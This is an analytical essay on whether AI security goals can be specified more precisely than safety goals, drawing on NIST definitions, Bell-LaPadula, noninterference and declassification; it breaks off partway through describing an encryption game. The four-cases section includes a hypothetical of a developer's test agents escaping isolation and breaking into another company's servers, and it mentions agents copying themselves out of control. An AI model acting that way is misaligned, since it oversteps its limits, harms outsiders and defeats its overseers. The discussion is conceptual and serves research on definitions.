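# How precisely security goals and safety goals can be specified in AI research

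## What it means to specify a goal precisely

In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that a system causes, usually by accident. Security is the protection of a system and its contents against deliberate attack. Both are also fields of AI research, and researchers and funders often have to choose between them. One argument for security is that its goals are easier to state exactly. An engineer who must stop outsiders from copying a file knows what to build, and a tester knows what to check, but to stop a chatbot from causing harm, they must first work out what counts as harm.

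If the argument holds, it matters for funding. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the allocation of money by funding agencies and foundations as one reason to distinguish the two fields. In *Why Security Comes First*, an essay from shortly before Donald Trump's second term, the policy researcher Miles Brundage calls protecting AI technology from theft and tampering the highest priority in AI policy. He thinks that AI companies are years behind on security, that nobody can govern a technology that thieves can copy, and that companies do not pay the full cost of lax protection. Someone could accept all of these reasons and still think security goals are as vague as any others.

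Vague goals are common in this research. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Forty-nine of the benchmarks, or 61%, gave the agent no security or safety requirement at all. Another 19 gave only a broad goal with the key word undefined, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Seven had checkable rules, and the remaining five were unclear. Developers tune their agents against benchmarks like these, so many of them are working toward a goal that nobody has written down. The review pools security with safety, so it doesn't show which of the two is vaguer.

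### The basic terms

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers most of the terms used here, and the examples are about an ordinary house.

NIST has two definitions of *safety*. One, from a US military standard, is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. The other is an expectation that a system will not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Under the second definition, whether a system is safe depends on the conditions specified. A gas boiler, for example, may be safe provided that someone services it every year and nobody blocks the flue.

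NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines *security* as "freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". NIST chose that wording to match a prevailing definition of safety, and read literally, it covers floods and staff mistakes as well as theft. The narrower and more familiar meaning requires an attacker. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks that preserves a system's confidentiality (the wrong people cannot read it), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (it works when the right people need it). In this narrower sense, a boiler is a safety matter and a front-door lock is a security matter, although people dispute where safety ends and security begins, and Hong and colleagues point out that the same rule can count as either.

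An *asset* is anything that a security measure is meant to protect. NIST's entry for the term covers tangible assets such as hardware and intangible ones such as data, software and reputation. Under one of its definitions, stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system) determine what each asset is worth. For AI, the assets Lin and colleagues identify include a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the training data and the computers that run the model.

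A *threat model* is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as modelling the attack and defence sides of something such as a system or a piece of data. A householder who buys a lock to stop an opportunist with a crowbar has a threat model, but it doesn't cover a burglar who bribes the cleaner. Lin and colleagues give a computing example. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise garbles the message, Bob's own calculation will almost always give a different number. But if Eve intercepts the message and alters it, she can recalculate the checksum to match, and Bob won't detect the change. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is calculated from both the message and a secret key that only she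 and Bob hold. The goal in English is the same in both cases, that the message should arrive unaltered, but what Alice has to build depends on whether the threat model includes Eve.

A *security policy* is the set of rules about who or what may read, change or use each asset. For example, "The cleaner may come in on Tuesdays, but not into the study" is a policy, and the keys and the alarm are ways of enforcing it. One definition in NIST's *security policy* entry makes the same distinction, in that policies generally cover "what" and "why" but not "how".

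A *specification* is a statement of what a system must or must not do, which people can use to judge its behaviour. "The front door locks within five seconds of closing" is an example. A formal specification is one written in a logic or as mathematics. *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification, and NIST's entry for the term requires "objective evidence" of this. A householder could gather evidence by timing a hundred closings of the door with a stopwatch. A locksmith who takes the mechanism apart and reasons about the spring gets closer to a proof, because the reasoning also covers closings that nobody timed.

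Checking a system is only as useful as the requirements it is checked against. NIST quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who says that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that the requirements are complete, well defined, and can be evaluated accurately.

### Precision and adequacy

Computers send data over a network in units called packets. An engineer can check the rule "no packet leaves this machine" for any hour of operation by monitoring every network connection. But suppose the owner made the rule to keep the payroll file private. An employee can still copy the file to a memory stick, and the rule also stops the machine from sending backups and answering email, which the owner needs it to do.

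"Do no harm" has the opposite problem. Almost everyone would accept it as an aim, and it settles easy cases, such as whether to poison a patient. It is much less useful for judging a surgeon who has to cut in order to heal. It also doesn't settle what an AI system should do when someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, since both worried parents and people who mean to hurt someone ask that question.

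*Precision* is the degree to which a specification settles, for every possible behaviour, whether that behaviour complies. *Adequacy* is the degree to which meeting the specification delivers what people wanted from it. A specification sorts everything a system could do into allowed behaviours A, forbidden behaviours F, and behaviours U that it leaves unsettled. It is perfectly precise when U is empty. If W is the set of behaviours people actually want, the specification is adequate to the extent that A lies inside W and F lies outside it. Precision and adequacy are independent because an engineer can always empty U by drawing an arbitrary line between A and F, without regard to W.

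In practice people often give up some adequacy to get precision. Hong and colleagues discuss a customer-service agent told not to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. What counts as asking explicitly is a matter of judgement. As a more precise substitute, they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation", which any program can check. But a passenger who types "please compensate me for the delay" has surely asked, and the tools would stay blocked until she replied with that one word. Hong and colleagues treat the choice of rule as an engineering decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong, which seems right. A company that loses money on every mistaken payout might accept the cruder rule.

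### Two gaps

A system with a specification can still fail in two places.

The first gap is between the specification and the program. In τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an airline's agent may not cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. The rule is precise, since the booking record settles every case. Yet Hong and colleagues observed that the agent can cancel such a trip anyway. The developers had put the rule in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, but nothing in the booking software enforced it. The specification was sound, and a simple check inside the cancellation tool would have enforced it.

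The second is between the specification and the world, including the wishes of the people who asked for the system. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing specifications with the plain-English requests behind them, uses sorting as an example. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A verifier, the software that proves a program correct, will pass it, because the verifier checks the program against the specification and has no access to the request. In the part of the *claimcheck* test data written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, every item that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

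Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "intent gap" to mean the distance between an informal request and what a program precisely does, and argues that AI-written code has widened it enormously. He wants to turn requests into specifications that machines can check, with the level of rigor depending on the program. A few tests that rule out the most likely misreadings may be enough for some programs, while others need a full specification and a proof.

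Engineers call work on the gap between specification and program *verification*, and work on the gap between specification and world *validation*. One definition in NIST's *validation* entry concerns whether a system meets stakeholders' "true needs and expectations", but another in the same entry, from the systems engineers' professional body INCOSE, concerns whether a system satisfies its specified requirements, which sounds much more like verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates the two tasks for AI. Researchers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, design and implement the system, and verify that it meets the specification. A proof can complete verification but not validation, because validation is about whether somebody asked for the right thing.

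### Three meanings of "more precise"

People who call one goal more precise than another may have any of three things in mind.

- **A yes-or-no test exists.** CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car voice assistants, has a rule for tools whose descriptions carry a label requiring confirmation. Before using such a tool, the assistant must list the details of the action and get the user's explicit agreement. Anyone with the log can check whether it did. Hong and colleagues call such rules verifiable, but they decline to fix a threshold, on the ground that verifiability lies on a spectrum and any cut-off would be arbitrary.
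- **Someone can attach a number.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites aviation, which keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. According to the same paper, AI is still far from quantifying its risks so precisely.
- **Competent judges agree on cases.** Hong and colleagues planned to write rules for 20 benchmarks that lacked checkable ones, and found it hard because the expected answers clashed. In CRMArenaPro, which tests agents for managing customer relations, one task expects the agent to refuse, as a breach of privacy, a question about whether recent discussions qualify a sales lead. Another task expects it to answer the same question in barely different words. No single rule fits both.

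A goal can be precise in one of these ways and imprecise in another. The aviation target is numerical, but no single uneventful flight shows whether an aircraft meets it. Airline staff would probably agree in nearly every case on whether a passenger has asked outright for compensation, although nobody has a mechanical test for it. Security goals may more often have yes-or-no tests while safety goals more often have numerical targets, in which case the answer to which is more precise would depend on the kind of precision meant.

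### The claim in premises

The argument for the greater precision of security goals goes like this:

1. Security goals refer to named assets and permitted actions.
2. Safety goals refer to harm in the open world.
3. Inspecting a system can settle whether it confines people and programs to the permitted actions on its assets, but it cannot settle whether the system will cause harm in the open world.
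4. Therefore, people can specify security goals more precisely than safety goals.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) defines security as protecting specific components, properties or functions of an AI system, and safety as dealing with the undesirable consequences of AI failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers one reason why safety goals are hard to specify in an open world. A foolproof statement of what is unacceptable could require listing an exponentially large number of behaviours, which nobody can do.

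The house example makes the third premise plausible. The householder can check whether the cleaner's key opens the study by trying it in the lock, but to know whether the boiler will ever hurt anyone, he would need to know about next winter's storms and the future lodger who will tape over the vent to stop a draught. Because the premise is about determining whether a system complies, it applies most directly when precision means having a yes-or-no test. Someone who takes precision to mean numerical measurement or agreement among judges would have to add something to the premise.

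The conclusion also concerns only how precisely people can state a goal. The advice that AI research should favour security follows only if precision is a good enough reason to prefer one goal to another.

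## How safety and security are told apart

Arguing that security goals are more precise than safety goals requires a way to tell the two apart, and engineers have never agreed on one. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, surveyed how engineers build systems whose failure can have serious consequences, and called the relationship between safety and security "much debated". AI researchers mostly use one of two distinctions. Some sort problems by intent, counting accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. Others sort by the direction of harm, so that safety covers harm the system does to its surroundings and security covers harm its surroundings do to it. The two distinctions give the same answer often enough that people switch between them without noticing.

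### Intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions", even when the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

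The example of Alice's message to Bob shows the appeal of this distinction. Noise on the line is a safety problem that a checksum can handle, while tampering by Eve, an attacker, is a security problem that requires an authentication code. The two problems also usually call for people with different training. Eve will look for the one weakness that noise would almost never hit, so engineers plan for the worst case against her, while planning for the average case may be enough for noise.

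"Unintended" is ambiguous unless we say who didn't intend the harm, because several people may contribute to it. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot for a friendly letter to a pensioner about an investment, and the chatbot writes one. The developer didn't intend the fraud, which suggests a safety problem, but the swindler did, which suggests a security problem. Lin and colleagues do list the deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, but their definition requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations. The swindler attacked none of these, since he only made a request and the chatbot worked normally.

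### Direction

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, first distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety objectives concern harm that a system might do to its external environment, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Security objectives concern protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders, such as someone trying to extract private records from a model's training data. The paper treats intent separately. Security researchers nearly always assume an adversary, while safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, although they now consider adversaries more often, particularly in work on existential risk.

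In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, without mentioning malice. In what they call the classical sense, safety is about the system's possibly harmful impact on its environment, and security is about the environment's possibly harmful impact on the system. Zhao adopts this distinction in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) but warns that it isn't a complete definition.

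A definition of security that leaves out malice oddly counts both noise on Alice's line and a flood in a data centre as security problems, because the environment is acting on the message or the system. NIST's broad definition does cover floods, but few people would call a flood a security breach. Qi and colleagues avoid this by including malicious actors in their description of security. The flood then doesn't clearly fit either category, since it harms the system rather than being harm the system causes, as a safety failure would be, and nobody intended it, as a security failure would require.

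Direction does make it easy to describe how one kind of failure leads to the other. Qi and colleagues describe a causal chain from a security failure to a safety failure, in which an attacker compromises part of a system, the system behaves abnormally, and people get hurt. Zhao gives examples of safety measures that create security weaknesses. Engineers add remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords to keep a system safe, but each gives an attacker another way in.

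### Where the two lines come from

McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Safety and Security* that safety engineering dates from the 1950s and cyber security from the 1960s, and he thinks the two disciplines are still not well integrated. In 1992 he, Alan Burns and John Dobson published a paper on the meaning of "safety" and "security". Qi and colleagues cite it on the interplay between protecting a system and protecting its surroundings.

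The 1992 paper also sorted failures by the harm they do. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) summarises this as a distinction between absolute harm, which concerns safety, and relative harm, which concerns security. A death is an absolute harm because the victim is worse off whatever happens to anyone else. A company whose designs leak to a competitor still has its designs, and is worse off mainly relative to the competitor. This fits the distinction by direction fairly well, since deaths and injuries usually happen outside the system, while the system's owner loses an advantage when designs leak.

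*Assurance of System Safety* also describes both safety and security requirements with a template that has slots for an asset, an undesired event and an agent. In a safety requirement, the asset is humans, animals or the environment, the event is harm to them, and the agent is the system. In a security requirement, the asset might be information, the event is unauthorised access or influence through some vulnerability, and the agent is an attacker. According to the survey, proving that the undesired event never happens means proving a "formal safety property" in both cases. In the theory of programs, this term means that something bad never happens in any single run, whether by accident or by attack. If the survey is right, any advantage in precision that security requirements have must come from the contents of the slots rather than from their logical form. For example, it may be easier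 to say what counts as unauthorised access than what counts as harm.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, combined intent with direction. The letters of SEMA stand for system, environment, malicious and accidental. They reviewed existing definitions and then used the framework to compare how people in three sectors (the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) use the two words. The comparison turned up both inconsistencies and overlaps. A simple version of the combination looks like this:

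| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm by the system to its environment** | A car's brakes fail and it hits someone | A swindler uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner |
| **Harm by the environment to the system** | A flood ruins a data centre | A thief copies a model's weights |

Almost everyone would call the brake failure a safety matter and the theft a security matter. Disagreements about the definitions are mostly about how to classify the swindler and the flood.

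Safety and security can also be treated together. Rushby describes the concept of dependability, which the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie introduced partly to have one term for reliability, safety, security and several related properties. A system is dependable if its users can justifiably rely on the service it delivers, and any departure from the required service is a failure, whoever or whatever caused it. Someone still has to specify the required service, which remains difficult.

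### Languages with one word

English has separate words for safety and security, but many other languages use one word for both. Chinese uses *anquan* and Russian uses *bezopasnost*, and Sarah Spiekermann also lists German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes English as one of the few languages that make the distinction.

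Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to work it out from context every time, and that it gets lost in titles, checklists and database fields. For example, the name of the field "security-informed safety" translates into Chinese as something like "safety-informed safety". Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word diplomats already use for protective arrangements, for security. Existing laws and standards would keep their names.

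Confusion between safety and security has caused practical difficulty before. Qi and colleagues recount that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, it was often easier to share safety technology, because information about security could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. American negotiators therefore had to explain which of the two they were offering when the other side's language had one word for both. An international agreement on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if one government takes the phrase to include defence against attackers and another does not.

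### Wider meanings in AI

English speakers who work on AI have partly merged the two words again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review supported by the UK government, takes safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", as Lin and colleagues point out. The 2026 edition also covers risks from malicious use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise uses "safety" as the broad term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and "security" for protecting the system and its assets.

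Lin and colleagues give a historical explanation for the broad use of "AI safety". When people began to worry about the safety of AI in the 2000s, they mostly had in mind future systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. They wanted protection from such a system, and whether the danger came from a flaw or an unforeseen interaction was secondary. As researchers recognised more risks, some kept using "AI safety" for the larger set.

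Others treat AI safety as part of AI security. Qi and colleagues cite a security writer, Joseph Thacker, for this view. NIST's broad definition of security would also include safety if human lives count as assets.

A slogan from the study of how security affects safety is that a system that isn't secure isn't safe. Imperial College London's *The interaction between safety and security* reports that commentators, mostly from the security side, have questioned whether an insecure system can be safe, and finds some support for them in cases where hackers compromised vehicles. If anything, the slogan is a reason to put safety above security, because if every safe system has to be secure, then asking for safety already includes asking for security, along with other things. On Zhao's more modest reading, a security problem can defeat an argument that a system is safe without thereby becoming a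 safety problem.

Using "safety" as an umbrella term that includes security doesn't guarantee that people will look at security. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama language models and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which concerned attacks on AI. Some funders have consistently used "safety" in the narrow sense. The US National Science Foundation's programme on "safe" learning systems, for example, explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

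According to Qi and colleagues, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) would treat alignment, system safety and security as three distinct concepts. In *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) defines alignment for his students at Stanford as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A system may do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people because, as Rushby noted, even correct operation can have serious consequences if the requirements were flawed. Conversely, a chess program that has learned to play for draws when its designers wanted wins is misaligned but hurts nobody. Most safety engineering for boilers and aircraft has nothing to do with alignment, because a boiler doesn't pursue goals.

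### Four cases

The two lines give these verdicts on four cases:

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker takes over a car and it crashes | Security | Security for the takeover, safety for the crash |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Security if the user is attacking it, unclear if the user is only curious | Security for the broken guardrail, safety for any harm from the answer |
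| A medical model is biased and nobody attacked it | Safety | Safety |
| An AI developer's test agents break into another company | Unclear | Safety for the developer, security for the other company |

Lin and colleagues call the hijacking of a car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. That description is sensible, but it doesn't follow from intent alone. If the hacker wanted the crash, the whole episode is an attack, and the injuries were not "unintended" on the hacker's part. To call the crash a safety failure, one has to draw the line by direction, that is, by where the harm landed.

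Separate labels for safety and security are useful because they determine what reviewers ask for. Zhao imagines a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) based on the claim that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The safety case fails, however thorough the hazard analysis was. Reviewers who use the single label *anquan* for both safety and security might ask only whether the hazard analysis was adequate, and never ask for a threat model or for evidence that the signature check works.

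**The jailbroken chatbot.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. If cases are sorted by intent, a determined jailbreaker is an attacker. But Qi and colleagues, who mention the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, admit a grey area because casual users also give chatbots hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Sorting by intent could therefore class only one of two users as an attacker, even if both typed identical words and got identical answers.

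Telling safety and security apart by direction works better here, because it separates two questions about a jailbreak that can have different answers. Critics of jailbreaking research say that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the instructions are useless. Both could be right, since a jailbreak may be a complete security failure but only a small safety failure. Judging the security failure complete, though, depends on whether anyone can say exactly what the guardrail was meant to block.

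Stamos lists jailbreaks under AI security and the deliberate misuse of AI by humans under AI safety, so in his scheme, too, jailbreaking a chatbot to commit fraud falls under both.

Suppose a diagnostic model does worse for some groups of patients because of the data it learned from. Both ways of telling safety from security class this as a safety problem, because nobody attacked the model and the harm runs from the model to the patients. Lin and colleagues give a similar example of a system that is secure against data breaches but still unsafe.

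The intent and direction tests stop agreeing if someone poisoned the training data on purpose. The model could then make the same mistakes about the same patients, but under the intent test the problem would be one of security rather than safety. An inspector with full access to the model might be unable to tell which it was without knowing where the data came from. Strictly applied, the direction test could also mean that ordinary bias involves a security failure. If skewed hospital records count as part of the environment, then the environment harmed the model before the model harmed anyone. Hardly anybody talks this way, which suggests that people who use the direction test rely on intent to rule such cases out.

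Suppose an AI developer is testing how well its agents can hack. The developer has isolated them from the internet, but they find a way out, work together and break into another company's servers.

Whether this is an accident or an attack depends on whose intent counts. If no person at the developer wanted the break-in, it is an accident for the developer. But the agents took coordinated steps to get into the other company's servers, and that company needed the same defences it would need against human intruders. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as adversaries. To classify the breach by intent, someone would first have to decide whether an AI agent can be an adversary, which the definition leaves open.

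Direction clearly distinguishes safety failures from security failures once the system is specified. The breach was a safety failure of the developer's agents, which harmed their environment, and a security failure of the other company's servers, which were harmed by something in their environment. These classifications don't contradict each other because they describe different systems.

Neither distinction clearly classifies what happened inside the developer's own system. The agents got around the isolation the developer had set up, so one part of the system defeated another. No malicious person was involved, and nothing crossed the boundary between system and environment at that point. *For Policy's Sake*, a 2025 forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, has the same difficulty. It describes AI security as protecting AI from malicious human actors, but lists under it the task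 of stopping autonomous agents from copying themselves out of their developers' control. Most engineers would probably call this a security task because it relies on access controls and monitoring, but that classifies it by its tools rather than by intent or direction.

### What the definition does to the claim

Whether security goals are more precise than safety goals depends a good deal on which of these definitions one picks. The claim that they are is strongest when the terms are defined by direction, so that security protects the system from its environment and safety protects the environment from the system. The owner of a system can list its parts and decide who may touch them, whereas the environment is everything else. The first two premises of the argument, about named assets and harm in the open world, make nearly the same point, so anyone who defines the terms by direction has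 already accepted most of the argument.

If safety concerns accidental harm and security concerns deliberate harm, the claim that security goals can be specified more precisely looks weaker. Safety then includes noise on Alice's line, and the rule that Bob must detect any single flipped bit is as exact as anything in cryptography. Security includes every deliberate abuse of a chatbot, and a developer who wants to stop people from using one for disinformation must first define disinformation. Both fields would contain precise goals and vague ones, and somebody would have to count or weigh them to find out which field's goals are more precise overall.

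If safety includes security, the claim that security goals are more precise than safety goals compares a part with the whole. A rule that nobody outside the company may copy a model's weights is then both a security goal and a safety goal, so some safety goals are precise. The only open question is whether the goals that concern attackers are more precise than the other safety goals. If security includes safety, even "do no harm" is a security goal, and the claim is hard to defend.

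Khlaaf's division may be the most useful one for testing the claim, because it separates system safety from alignment. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is a numerical system safety target, whereas the alignment goal "the model should do what its designers intend" has no number. Security goals could easily be more precise than alignment goals but no more precise than system safety goals. Much of the claim's appeal probably comes from comparing the most exact security goals, such as preventing anyone from copying a file, with the vaguest alignment goals.

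## What a precise security goal looks like

The best-known exact security goals date from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists began to write them as mathematics. Access control specifies who may open which file. Noninterference requires that nothing one user does can affect what another user sees. Indistinguishability requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing from an encrypted message. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and only access control closely fits the premise that security goals refer to named assets and permitted actions.

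### Access control

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) modelled a computer shared by people with different military clearances. A *subject* is a running program that acts for a user, and an *object* is a file or other piece of data. Each subject has a clearance and each object has a classification, on the same scale, for example unclassified, secret and top secret. Subjects and objects also have need-to-know categories, such as project names.

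The part of the system's state that matters most is the set b of pairs (S, O) in which subject S currently has access to object O. A state is secure if every pair in b meets two conditions:

- clearance(S) ≥ classification(O)
- categories(S) ⊇ categories(O), which means that S has every category that O has

Bell and LaPadula call any state that is not secure a compromise. Suppose a cook with no clearance, a clerk with secret clearance and a general with top secret clearance share a machine that holds an unclassified menu, a secret payroll and a top secret war plan, with no need-to-know categories. A state specifies who has which files open. There are nine possible pairs of person and file, and a state can include any combination of them, so there are 2⁹ = 512 states. In six of the pairs, the person's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification: the cook may open the menu, the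 clerk may open the menu and the payroll, and the general may open all three files. The 2⁶ = 64 states that include only these pairs are secure, and the other 448 are compromises. The specification is perfectly precise because it classifies every state as one or the other.

A real machine has far too many states to check one by one, so Bell and LaPadula used a proof by induction, which they called the Basic Security Theorem. It assumes that clearances, classifications and categories never change, and that the system grants new access only when the new pair meets both conditions. Suppose the system starts in a secure state and makes one move. The old pairs still meet the conditions because no label has changed, and any new pair meets them by assumption. The second state is therefore secure, and by the same reasoning so is every later one.

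Bell and LaPadula also proved a version in which the system may raise a subject's clearance or lower an object's classification, because neither change can make a permitted pair forbidden. Lowering the general's clearance while he has the war plan open would make that pair forbidden. They had looked into changes like this but had not yet written up the results, and they suspected that a system allowing them might not be practical.

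Bell and LaPadula wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is secure, and insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". They acknowledged that their theorem applies only if nothing can bypass the rule for granting access, and only to the computer, which is one part of a larger system of people and paper. A machine that refuses every request meets their definition, much as a program that always returns an empty list meets a careless specification for sorting. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* later showed that one can prove the same theorem for obviously insecure models.

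Bell and LaPadula noticed another problem themselves. If the general is allowed to add text to a file labelled secret, he can paste in part of the war plan, and the clerk can then read it. Later versions of the model forbid this with a second rule, known as "no write down". According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2008), if a subject can read one object and alter another at the same time, the object he alters must not be at a lower level than the one he reads.

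Even with both rules, the clerk could pass secrets to the cook. Suppose they share a disk, and the cook gets an error message whenever it is full. The clerk can send the payroll one binary digit at a time, filling the disk to signal a one and emptying it to signal a zero. The cook never opens a forbidden file, so every state counts as secure.

### Noninterference

To rule out signals like this, the goal has to cover everything the cook can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed such a goal. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

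Their model is a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state with each command, and shows each user some output. Let w be a sequence of commands, and let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

see(u, w) = see(u, P_G(w))

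In other words, the members of G′ see exactly what they would have seen if the members of G had never touched the machine. Here is a short program that meets the definition when G is the clerk and G′ is the cook:

```
add:   count[user] = count[user] + 1
show:  print count[user]
```

Each user has a counter, can add one to it, and can see its value. If the clerk adds, the cook adds and the clerk adds again, the cook sees 1. If the clerk's commands are deleted, the cook still sees 1. Deleting the clerk's commands from any sequence never changes what the cook sees, because he sees only his own counter and only his own commands change it. But if a programmer changes the second line so that it prints the sum of all the counters, the cook sees 3 with the clerk's commands and 1 without them, and the program violates noninterference. The disk violates it too, since the error message depends on what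 the clerk has stored.

Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of these assertions, and they show that many familiar policies can be written this way. They express military security as the requirement that users do not interfere with users at lower levels. The policy that only the security officer can change people's permissions becomes the requirement that commands to change permissions have no effect on what anyone sees when someone else issues them. SRI, the research institute where they worked, says noninterference has been quite successful as a formal basis for military security policies and for checking the systems that enforce them.

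Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* present it as an advantage that the definition describes the aim of a policy rather than a mechanism, but note that it may be hard to apply to real systems. They also list assumptions that are easy to miss: secrets enter the machine only through commands, so it holds none when it starts, and people learn things only through its outputs. The definition therefore does not protect a secret that was already on the disk at the start.

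Goguen and Meseguer thought that security policies were generally simple and should be easy to state, but they did not think the whole job was easy. They described four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing that need as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only verification is purely mathematical.

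### What a password checker gives away

Later researchers adapted noninterference to protect secret data as well as secret commands. In this version, a program has a secret input and a public input, and changing the secret must make no difference to the public output. A password checker cannot meet this requirement:

```
if guess == password then print "yes" else print "no"
```

Suppose someone enters "tulip" into a program that checks passwords. The program prints "yes" if the password is "tulip" and "no" if it is "maple", so its output depends on the secret. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a wrong guess leaks information, because the attacker learns one thing that the password is not. With a four-digit PIN, a wrong guess rules out one possibility in 10,000. Noninterference forbids even a leak this small, so a password checker that met it would have to give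 everyone the same answer, which would make it useless.

Besides passwords, Sabelfeld and Sands mention a statistics office that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and a seller who reveals information once the buyer has paid. These systems exist partly to release information, so their security goal has to state which releases are permitted.

One way to do this is to describe which secrets must remain indistinguishable to the attacker. Let s(m) be what the attacker sees when the secret is m. Suppose the owner is willing to reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else. The requirement is that for all numbers m and n,

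if m and n are both odd or both even, then s(m) = s(n)

The attacker may be able to tell 3 from 4, but not 3 from 5. If we drop the condition on the left, so that any two secrets must look alike, we get ordinary noninterference. For the password checker, the condition is that both passwords equal the guess or both differ from it. The checker above meets this requirement. A checker that also printed the first letter of the password would fail, because "maple" and "tulip" both differ from the guess "zebra" but would produce different outputs.

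This goal specifies what the program may release in one run, which is often not enough. Someone who can try all 10,000 PINs will find the right one, even though each answer complies with the goal. If the bank locks the card after three wrong guesses, a thief who guesses at random has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN, but the limit of three is a separate requirement that somebody has to choose.

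Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on permitted disclosure by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens, and when. A goal can specify one of these exactly and leave the others unspecified. In their example, a shop is allowed to record up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose which four can collect all sixteen digits in four purchases.

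Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for judging definitions of permitted disclosure. Two programs that behave identically should get the same verdict. A program that satisfies noninterference should still count as secure. Adding a permission to release something should never make a secure program insecure, and a permitted release should not hide some other leak. Sabelfeld and Sands found a fast-growing number of competing definitions, often with unclear relationships to one another. Experts could disagree about which definition captured the goal even when each one was precise.

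Writing these permissions for a whole program can also take a lot of work. *Noninterference and nondeducability*, a later set of slides from Purdue University, calls it impractical, partly because large programs would need so many permissions and partly because the choice often belongs to users rather than programmers.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a problem with one well-known definition of permitted release. Suppose a policy permits a program to reveal the hash of a password, a scrambled version that websites store instead of the password itself. Under this definition, the program may then print the password too, provided that no other password has the same hash, because someone with unlimited time could work out the password from the hash. The definition does not account for the fact that real attackers have limited time.

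### The encryption game

In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that a good encryption scheme should hide everything about a message from anyone with realistic computing power, not just make the full text hard to recover. A scheme falls short of this standard if it lets an eavesdropper who can't read an order tell that it is either "attack" or "defend", and which is more likely.

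Their idea leads to a test called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. It takes the form of a game between an attacker and a challenger, who holds the key. For a scheme with a shared secret key, the game goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages she likes and gets back their encryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
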